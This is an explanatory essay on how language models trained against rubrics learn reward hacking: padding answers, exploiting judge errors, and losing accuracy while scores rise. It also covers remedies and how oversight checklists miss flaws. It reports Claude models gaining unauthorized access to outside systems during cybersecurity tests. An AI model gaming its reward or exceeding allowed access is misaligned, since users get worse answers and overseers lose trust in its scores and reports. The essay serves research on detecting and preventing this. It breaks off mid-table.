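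## What happens when an AI is trained to satisfy the list?

Most things that reviewers examine do not change in response to the reviewer's checklist. A tumor looks the same whether or not it is on a radiologist's list, although managers who commit fraud can learn which signs auditors check and adapt. AI training makes this adaptation routine, because developers now use lists of criteria to decide which answers a model should learn to give.

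In reinforcement learning, a model answers many prompts, each answer earns a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A program can calculate the reward for a math problem with a known solution, but not for medical advice. Developers therefore often use a rubric for each prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

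reward = (*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *m* is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. If a criterion describes a fault, *m* is 1 when the answer avoids the fault.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a dangerous fever, and the rubric gives 10 points for recommending emergency care, 5 for listing warning signs and 5 for explaining how to keep the baby comfortable. An answer that does everything except recommend emergency care gets a reward of 10/20, or 0.5.

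Training can also reduce the rubric's coverage, the share of a model's flaws that it names. Suppose a model's answers have ten flaws on average and the rubric names eight of them, so coverage is 80%. If training removes six of those eight, the rubric names two of the remaining four flaws, and coverage falls to 50%. If the model also learns to write longer answers that add four flaws the rubric doesn't name, coverage falls to two of eight, or 25%.

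### The case for training on checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that checklists can work well. The researchers had an AI model read several answers of varying quality to each of 130,000 instructions, work out how an answer could fail, and write a checklist for that instruction. They then used the checklists to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model.

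The model trained with checklists improved on all five benchmarks tested, while every other kind of automatic feedback gave mixed results. One test compared directed with open-ended judging by having the same AI judge score answers with and without a checklist. On InFoBench, which tests whether answers follow detailed instructions, the model's score rose from 78.1% to 84.1% after training with checklists and fell to 76.1% after training without them. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, a specialized reward model produced a much larger gain than checklists did.

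In the first experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material, and suit its context.

The training method may also have limited the problem. The judge scored only answers that the model had written before training, and the model then learned to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. It could not try new kinds of answer and learn which ones the judge would reward. In the experiments that follow, it could, because the judge scored new answers throughout training.

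### Criteria the judge credits by mistake

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward without doing what its developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two causes. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it does not meet, or the judge may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but their marks did not affect training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three stronger judges rejected.

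With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The share also rose similarly for models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

AI judges also make mistakes on ordinary work, but training rewards answers that trigger those mistakes. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria, which gave little indication of how often it would wrongly credit the answers that training produced. Both judges made a similar mix of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied claims as stated, or accepted claims that were on the right topic but weren't what the criterion required.

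### What the rubric leaves out

A more accurate judge reduced this first problem but not the second. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger judges compare the untrained model's medical answers with those it gave after training with GPT-OSS-120B. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they did not, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings show what had changed:

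| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and answers contained more false claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% to criteria that penalized a fault, such as a false statement. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria that it met fell from 51.6%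 to 49.6%.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. The judges without the rubric also had instructions, which listed the first five qualities in the table and included a rule that an answer with many items and several errors should score lower than a shorter, accurate one. The 78.4% may therefore overstate how strongly an unguided reader would prefer the untrained model.

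The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which 22.5% of the weight is for avoiding faults. But the model had not trained on those rubrics, and the judges giving these ratings did not see them, so the balance cannot explain the smaller fall. A proper test would train one model on balanced rubrics and another on unbalanced ones.

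### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, points for meeting several easier criteria can offset the points lost for missing the crucial advice, as in the fever example.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench with two sets of criteria. The first set was specific to each question, similar to the training rubrics. The second set, which they kept out of training, contained broader criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. They called the score on this set "appropriateness". After training, the score on the question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

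When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was to avoid an emergency referral so wordy or indirect that it could distract the parent from seeking care.

Before training began, the researchers measured the incentive to write such answers. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and had the training judge score them again. Adding a mention of a relevant item, without any analysis, raised the reward by an average of 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a simple rewording changed it.

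To fix this, they grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. Suppose a model always lists the warning signs of a dangerous fever in a baby but recommends emergency care in only 10% of its answers. If it learns to explain how to keep the baby comfortable every time, its average reward rises by 0.25 when the criteria are scored separately and added up, but by only 0.10 when all three must be met. If it then learns to recommend emergency care every time, its average reward rises by another 0.45 with separate scoring and by 0.90 with grouping. Grouping therefore gives the model more reward for adding the missing advice and less for adding easy extras.

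The researchers tried this with the original wording of the criteria. They also developed a fuller version, ProRubric, which rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail.

| How the researchers calculated the reward | Appropriateness | Question-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
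| Criteria added up, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score after reading the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Criteria added up, plus one about appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric, plus the same extra criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

### Gaps or addition?

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third, which is good evidence that addition caused some of the loss. Length alone does not explain the loss, since answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate.

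But adding a missing criterion helped almost as much. The researchers also scored whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. This recovered 8.2 points even though they still added up the criteria. ProRubric and the extra criterion together recovered 17.1 points, close to the 19.0-point sum of their separate gains, so they seem to correct mostly different problems.

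The extra criterion had two advantages. It asked for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, and it carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group. Because of the overlap with the physicians' criteria, the researchers do not count it as part of their method. Some of their evidence against adding up scores may also have another explanation. A judge that gives one overall score after reading the whole list can mark an answer down for a fault that no criterion names, which may partly explain why that method works.

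The results therefore support both explanations about equally, and neither accounts for the whole loss. Even with both remedies, the model remained 11 points below where it started. One reason is that ProRubric still adds up the groups, so extra material still raises the score. The model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

### Subjects where answers did not get worse

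The researchers also trained models on science, dialogue and writing, and scored answers in these subjects and medicine on the same general criteria, such as whether an answer avoids repetition and suits its context. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

Two AI judges then compared the trained and untrained models' responses without seeing a rubric. Both almost always preferred the trained model's writing. They also preferred its dialogue, though less consistently. In science, one judge preferred the trained model in 99% of the pairs it decided, while the other preferred the untrained model in 90%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, so whether they were worse depends partly on how much a reader values completeness.

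The subjects may differ partly because a model can meet the criteria more easily in some than in others. Naming an item without analyzing it earned a substantial reward in medicine, a smaller one in dialogue, and nothing detectable in writing or science, where criteria might require a full derivation. However, the rubrics in all four subjects rewarded relevant material that nobody had asked for, and the researchers could not explain why writing improved anyway.

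How developers use the rubric may also matter. In the same study, a model trained to imitate existing answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model's 54.1. This may simply be because those answers were better than anything the small model could write. But the result fits *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, in which a model also learned successfully from existing answers. Using a rubric to choose among finished answers may be safer than letting a model search for whatever the rubric rewards.

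### Making the rubric harder to exploit

A model can learn a trick more easily if the same criteria reward it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignored a random share of the criteria at each step. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained without this change, its medical score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

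Ignoring about half of the criteria slowed the decline. Late in training, the average score from the stronger judge was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on difficult medical questions, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on research questions. The peak scores were closer together, so the method seems to mainly preserve earlier gains. Ignoring 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse medical results than ignoring none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover every aspect of quality.

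Randomly selecting criteria from the list mostly helps with criteria that the training judge wrongly credits. It cannot make up for criteria missing from the list. On average, it also leaves the relative value of the criteria unchanged, so a model can still gain from padding its answers.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. One AI model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms that the defect is serious, another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

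When tested on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, the revised rubrics gave that answer the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics that an AI model wrote in one attempt. On one set of tests, the average number of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria. Accuracy fell to 72% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers.

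The revised rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after training. But the search can find only defects that the attacking model exposes and the judge detects. A model may find others during training, which is a reason to keep revising the rubric.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises the checklist after each stage of training. Fan and Yoon were responding to a weakness in AI judges. When they deleted everything in an answer that met a particular criterion, GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82% of the time. Their system rewords unclear criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model being trained often fails, and checks that the answer contains the required content.

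With a 4-billion-parameter model, keeping the rubric's original wording and weights throughout training lowered the final score by 3.17 points on difficult medical questions and 4.40 on questions about dental X-rays. Training a new model on the final rubric alone recovered only 5% and 21% of the full method's gains, respectively. Fan and Yoon suggest that the order of revisions matters, because a rubric adapted to the mistakes a model makes late in training may not suit a model early in training. Ordinary training on the original rubric did score higher than training on the final one, though the researchers ran each version only once.

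The revisions must preserve the meaning of the original criteria, which stops the rubric from drifting toward whatever the model already does. But this rule also means the system clarifies the existing criteria without adding any that their author forgot.

### Criteria kept out of training

Developers can check for this kind of damage by testing a model on held-out criteria, which never affect its reward. The physicians' criteria served this purpose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The question-specific score alone would have made the training look like a success.

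The held-out criteria should come from someone other than the rubric's author. Setting aside a random half of the rubric would be a weaker test, because anything the author forgot would be missing from both halves. Developers also should not train on the held-out criteria later. Once they add a nearly identical criterion to the training rubric, as the researchers did with appropriateness, a higher score no longer shows that the model has improved in ways nobody specified.

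The measured fall in appropriateness also depends on the judge. For the same answers, it was 8.2 points with a judge from the same family as the training judge and 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from a different company. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' markings almost as well as the average physician did, which is a reason to trust the larger figure.

Developers also need to run the test early. When the researchers repeated the medical training and tested the model every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

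## Why do gaps in a list go unnoticed, and how can they be estimated?

People who work from a list tend to assume that it covers nearly everything, even when warned that it doesn't, so they easily overlook its gaps. A held-out test can expose a gap in a rubric only if the test's author thought of something the rubric's author forgot.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Some participants saw a pruned version without three of the named branches. Participants read that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities" and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

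Anyone who noticed the omissions should have moved the missing branches' share to "other". The results, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give in *Facts vs. Fears*, show that people moved little of it:

| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" with the pruned diagram | "Other" after a full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition and mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
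| Students; battery, fuel and engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition and mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

The first group of students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" and gave the rest to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share when the same branches were missing. But only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 saw the pruned one, so the difference from the students is uncertain.

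In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. A short list might similarly lead a reviewer to expect fewer flaws in total and stop looking sooner. This is an extrapolation, since people in these experiments only estimated frequencies and never had to find a fault.

Doctors also underestimate the diagnoses that a list leaves out. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The others got a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above"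 on the short list. The estimated probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

### Why "other" seems so small

Giving "other" a small share could be reasonable, because someone who sees a diagram of why cars fail to start may expect it to include the main causes and leave little out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others. The availability explanation is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the word "other" brings few to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that people think of a missing cause but file it under a branch they can see, perhaps by counting a loose ignition wire as a battery problem.

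Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the diagram was. To study the other two explanations separately, they also had people think up causes and sort causes into categories. They found that availability was a widespread source of error and that ambiguity added to it when the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the error. A warning that the list is incomplete may therefore do little good, because people don't think of what is missing and the warning gives them no examples.

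However, forgetting cannot explain everything. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 doctors about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of only one outcome: death in the hospital, death within a year of leaving it, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The four average estimates should have added up to 100% but came to 164%. The doctors could hardly have forgotten the other outcomes, so naming an outcome seems to have been enough to make it more plausible. The incomplete lists in Kämmer and colleagues' diagnosis experiment may have influenced students in the same way.

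Redelmeier and colleagues recommend splitting a broad "other" category into specific possibilities, but asking people to supply those possibilities can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave "other" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of many reasons was harder, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. The people who relied on this feeling of difficulty were those who knew little about the subject. It may therefore be better to ask an inexperienced reviewer for two or three possible omissions than for ten.

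### When reminders make remembering harder

Seeing some items from a set can also make the rest harder to recall, an effect psychologists call part-list cueing. Research on it dates to Slamecka (1968), according to the *part-list cuing effect* entry in Loterre, an online scientific vocabulary. In one of Slamecka's experiments, people studied a list of words. Those who then received half of the words as reminders recalled fewer of the remaining words than those who received no reminders.

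The reminders may disrupt the order in which people would otherwise recall the words, or they may suppress memory of the other words. Bäuml and Aslan found in *Part-List Cuing Can Be Transient and Lasting* that neither explanation covers every case. In their experiments, the harm was temporary when people had learned the words as a closely connected set and lasting when they had not.

If the same happens with flaws, taking a checklist away will not always restore a reviewer's ability to think freely. But recalling words from a recent study session is quite different from drawing on years of expertise, and a reviewer also has the work itself as a prompt. Part-list cueing had little or no apparent effect on Kämmer and colleagues' students, who wrote down the right diagnosis about as often with an incomplete list as without one. It may matter more for someone writing a checklist, who has to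 produce the items from memory. That person can guard against it by writing down their own ideas before reading an existing list.

### Do AI models fail to think of criteria, or fail to choose them?

Developers increasingly use AI models to write the lists. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) examines whether a model's list has gaps because the model never generates the missing criteria or because it generates them and then leaves them out. The tasks came from due diligence, the investigation of a company's contracts and finances before a deal. For each task, legal experts had written 58 to 73 criteria for judging the finished work. The researchers' system received only the instructions and the documents.

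The system searched the documents by proposing criteria freely, going through the contracts provision by provision, following each person or company from one document to another, and checking whether the analysis reflected each stated fact. These four methods produced a pool of 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task. The system then ranked the criteria by how closely each resembled its nearest neighbors in the pool, in effect treating repetition as a sign of importance.

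The table shows the share of the experts' criteria that the system's top choices covered, averaged over four tasks that the researchers had not used to develop the system. For comparison, the last column shows the share covered when the researchers used the experts' list to pick the most useful candidates from the same pool.

| Criteria kept | System's own ranking | Chosen using the experts' list |
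|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24% | 82% |
| 60 | 35% | 88% |
| 200 | 72% | 88% |

The system's list of 60 criteria missed 65% of what the experts wanted. The system never generated 12% of what they wanted, and it generated another 53% but didn't select it for the list. Selection therefore caused about four-fifths of the gap.

A better selection method might close much of the gap. Ranking criteria by repetition favors near-duplicates, so it is a poor way to build a short list with broad coverage. The researchers also had an AI model prune the pool, but this removed useful criteria and gave worse results than dropping the least repeated ones. They did not test selecting each criterion by what it adds to those already chosen.

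Searching in a new way helped much more than generating more criteria in the same way. Adding one of the document searches raised the pool's coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while all the attempts to generate more criteria added at most 1.5 points combined. Sun and colleagues' code reviews also improved more with varied information than with repetition.

The exact figures are tentative because there were only four test tasks and the same AI model both wrote the criteria and judged the matches. Coverage here is also a share of the experts' criteria, not of the flaws in the work, so a requirement that both the experts and the model left out would not count as a gap.

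### Conflicts that the rubric does not settle

A rubric can also leave out how to weigh its criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two options and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and is short. If naming two options and mentioning the cost carry 35% of the weight each, and picking one option and being short carry 15% each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, the second wins by the same margin, so a rubric that lists the four qualities without weights doesn't determine a winner.

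The researchers tested whether AI judges recognize such cases. They gave six models the results of comparing two answers on five criteria, so the models did not have to judge the answers themselves. The models could declare a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the models had to call the comparison undetermined, and the instructions banned deciding by majority.

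All six models were right whenever one answer clearly won or the two were equal. But in the 1,345 conflicts, they declared a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Swapping the order of the answers changed many of these choices. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on more criteria, so the choice matched the banned majority rule.

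These models answered without reasoning first. Three models that did reason, including two of the original six, broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning cannot supply a weight that the rubric omits. When GPT-6.1-sol judged full answers under a rubric that didn't say how to handle conflicts, it did not state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Someone who reads only the verdict would have no reason to suspect a gap in the rubric. Developers can make these gaps visible by letting a judge answer "the rubric does not decide" and requiring it to state any weighting it adds.

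### Finding criteria where answers differ

Comparing several attempts at a task can reveal requirements that are hard to imagine in advance. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has AI models attempt the same task independently, then looks for important differences that the rubric doesn't cover. In the paper's example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas, and another has the same numbers pasted in. A rubric that checks only the numbers gives both the same score, but the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone changes the data. Comparing the attempts suggests adding a criterion that the totals must update.

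On 259 spreadsheet tasks, an AI judge passed 29.5% of wrong outputs when using RubricCraft's rubrics, compared with 42.6% when using rubrics that a model had written from the task and the original spreadsheet. Comparing attempts probably accounts for less than half of this improvement, because RubricCraft also saw how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original, and 244 of its 302 rubrics needed no repair.

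In a separate test that isolates the idea better, the researchers repaired rubrics by comparing attempts from three different models. The rubrics' coverage of the required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6% on 27 tasks. Repairs based on a single attempt produced no such gain. AI reviewers examined 19 of the repairs that only the three-model comparison prompted, and judged 11 as improvements and 4 as harmful. Some of the harm came from accepting a mistake that all three models had made.

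*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) looks for criteria in human preferences instead. An AI model lists 5 to 15 qualities on which a preferred answer differs from a rejected one. The system merges the lists from many pairs and drops qualities, sometimes including length, that don't predict which answer people prefer. Like RubricCraft, it can discover a flaw only if at least one answer avoids it.

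### Estimating how many flaws remain

Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws reviewers have missed, though it doesn't identify them. Ecologists use it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check how many in a second catch have marks. If few do, the lake probably holds many more fish than they have caught.

Since the early 1990s, software researchers have applied the same idea to inspections, with two reviewers in place of two catches. Suppose the first reviewer finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same. The second reviewer found *m* of the first reviewer's *n*₁ flaws, which suggests a detection rate of *m*/*n*₁. If the second reviewer found the same share of all *N* flaws, then *n*₂ = *N* × *m*/*n*₁, and

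*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

If one reviewer finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about 5 remain, and the team can decide whether that is few enough to stop.

The formula assumes that the flaws one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other. A shared checklist breaks this assumption. Suppose a piece of work has 40 flaws, 20 of them on the list, and two reviewers work independently. Each has an 80% chance of finding any on-list flaw and a 30% chance of finding any off-list flaw. On average, the results are:

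| | On-list flaws | Off-list flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each reviewer | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 1.8 | 14.6 |
| Found by at least one | 19.2 | 10.2 | 29.4 |
| Missed by both | 0.8 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 20 | 33 |

For all flaws together, the estimate is 22 × 22 / 14.6, or about 33. The reviewers have found about 29, which suggests that about 4 remain, but about 11 actually do, nearly all of them off-list. The estimate is too low because the list leads both reviewers to the same flaws, and the formula gives a lower total when their findings overlap more.

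The error grows as the list becomes more distracting. If the reviewers found no off-list flaws, the estimated total would be 20, the number on the list, and the work would seem to have almost no flaws left.

Giving reviewers different lists causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. In the earlier example of two software readers with different perspectives, each found 80% of the defects in their own half and 12% of those in the other half. With 100 defects, each would find 46, and they would have an average of 9.6 in common. The estimate would be 46 × 46 / 9.6, or about 220. A team that divides up the work should therefore not use the simple formula.

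When reviewers share a list, one possible remedy is to estimate on-list and off-list flaws separately, as in the last row of the table. In this example, that gives the right total of 40. In practice, the off-list estimate would be very unreliable because it depends on so few shared findings. There is about a 15% chance that the two reviewers would have no off-list flaw in common, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

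Some off-list flaws are also harder to find than others. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of finding each of ten flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of the other ten, each would still find six on average. But they would have 2.6 in common instead of 1.8, and the estimate would fall from 20 to about 14. More elaborate versions of capture-recapture add reviewers to account for differences in difficulty, but even then the reviews provide little information about flaws that almost nobody can find. Two runs of the same AI model are a particularly poor pair of reviewers for this purpose because they are likely to miss the same flaws.

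### Planting flaws that are not on the list

Planting flaws of kinds that the list doesn't name gives a direct measure of how often a reviewer catches such off-list flaws. If a reviewer finds 3 of 10 planted flaws, the detection rate is 30%. If the same reviewer also finds 6 real off-list flaws, the estimated total of real off-list flaws is 6 / 0.3 = 20, so about 14 remain undetected.

Ten seeded flaws give only a rough estimate. Finding 3 of 10 is consistent with a true detection rate from about 7% to 65%, which would put the total between about 9 and 90. Pooling results from many reviews can give a more precise rate.

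Seeding doesn't depend on how much two reviewers agree, so a shared list cannot bias the estimate in the same way. The weakness of seeding is that someone has to think of off-list flaws to plant. That person will tend to choose flaws that come to mind easily, and reviewers may find those more easily too. If reviewers catch 30% of the seeded flaws but only 10% of the real off-list ones, the estimate will be a third of the true number.

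Real mistakes that were found only after an earlier review are better material, because at least one reviewer had already missed them. People who have never seen the checklist can also suggest flaws without its items influencing what they recall. Neither source helps with a kind of flaw that nobody has yet recognized.

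## How should an oversight protocol divide effort between a list and free search?

Overseers cannot prove from an estimate that a list is complete, so they have to decide how much effort to spend checking the list and how much to spend looking for anything not on it. Regulators and AI companies already do some of both.

### How AI oversight does it now

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This part of the review is directed, but companies must also draw up their own list of serious risks to public health, safety, public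 security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, taking past incidents and near misses into account.

This second search is open, but the Code's text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, prompts companies with 37 possible sources of risk, such as a model's ability to evade human oversight. The Code calls them "non-exhaustive", but the experiments with fault diagrams suggest that such a label does little to make people think of sources missing from the list. Companies must also include open-ended testing when they evaluate each risk they have identified. Testers working on cyberattacks might discover a surprising hacking ability this way and still miss a danger of another kind.

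The rules on identifying risks and testing models do not require an estimate of what both searches missed. The closest requirement is a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment. Companies must also send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. If a problem appears in 1% of outputs, five samples have only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 samples.

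Someone also has to keep the list of named risks up to date. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. They warned that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office.

Companies divide the work in a similar way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, a kind of stress test. The fixed tests are checklist-directed. Monitoring and auditing can uncover problems that nobody listed, but only if the monitor or auditor is free to report them.

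A search can also fail because it leaves out relevant material, even when the searchers know what they are looking for. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

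Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 40%, and the company already knew about all four when it designed the search.

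For rare events, planting realistic examples and counting how many the first scan catches is much more informative than reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Even if a sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 470,000 incidents among the 472 million unflagged transcripts.

### When an outsider reviews the review

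Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from misalignment, which occurs when a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It argues separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. It also claims that the company has done sufficient threat modeling, which is the analysis of how a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also evaluates its automated monitoring, but such an evaluation can count misses only among the behaviors the testers thought to include.

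Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so its claims largely determined what they examined, but they were free to criticize anything. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a judgment about off-list misses, which nobody had measured. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, so it could have suppressed an unwelcome open-ended finding. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

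An earlier review shows what an open reading can add. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and objected that the argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. A checklist drawn from the company's argument would not have included that danger. METR grouped its criticisms under headings such as "analytical rigor", which are broad enough to cover almost any flaw.

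A reviewer's access to evidence also matters. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether a model has crossed a stated threshold is a question that belongs on a checklist, so access to more evidence can improve checklist-directed review as well as open-ended review.

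### Dividing two reviews

Suppose an overseer has the resources for two reviews of the same work, and the reviewers make independent mistakes. As in the opening section's example, a reviewer with the list finds 80% of on-list flaws and 30% of off-list flaws, while an open-ended reviewer finds 50% of both.

If the list covers half of the flaws, two reviewers with the list miss 4% of the on-list flaws (0.2 × 0.2) and 49% of the off-list flaws (0.7 × 0.7), so they find 73.5% of all flaws. Two open-ended reviewers miss 25% of both kinds and find 75% overall. One reviewer with the list and one without it miss 10% of the on-list flaws and 35% of the off-list flaws, and find 77.5% overall.

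For any coverage *c*, the shares found are:

list twice = 0.51 + 0.45*c*

open twice = 0.75

one of each = 0.65 + 0.25*c*

| Coverage | List twice | Open twice | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
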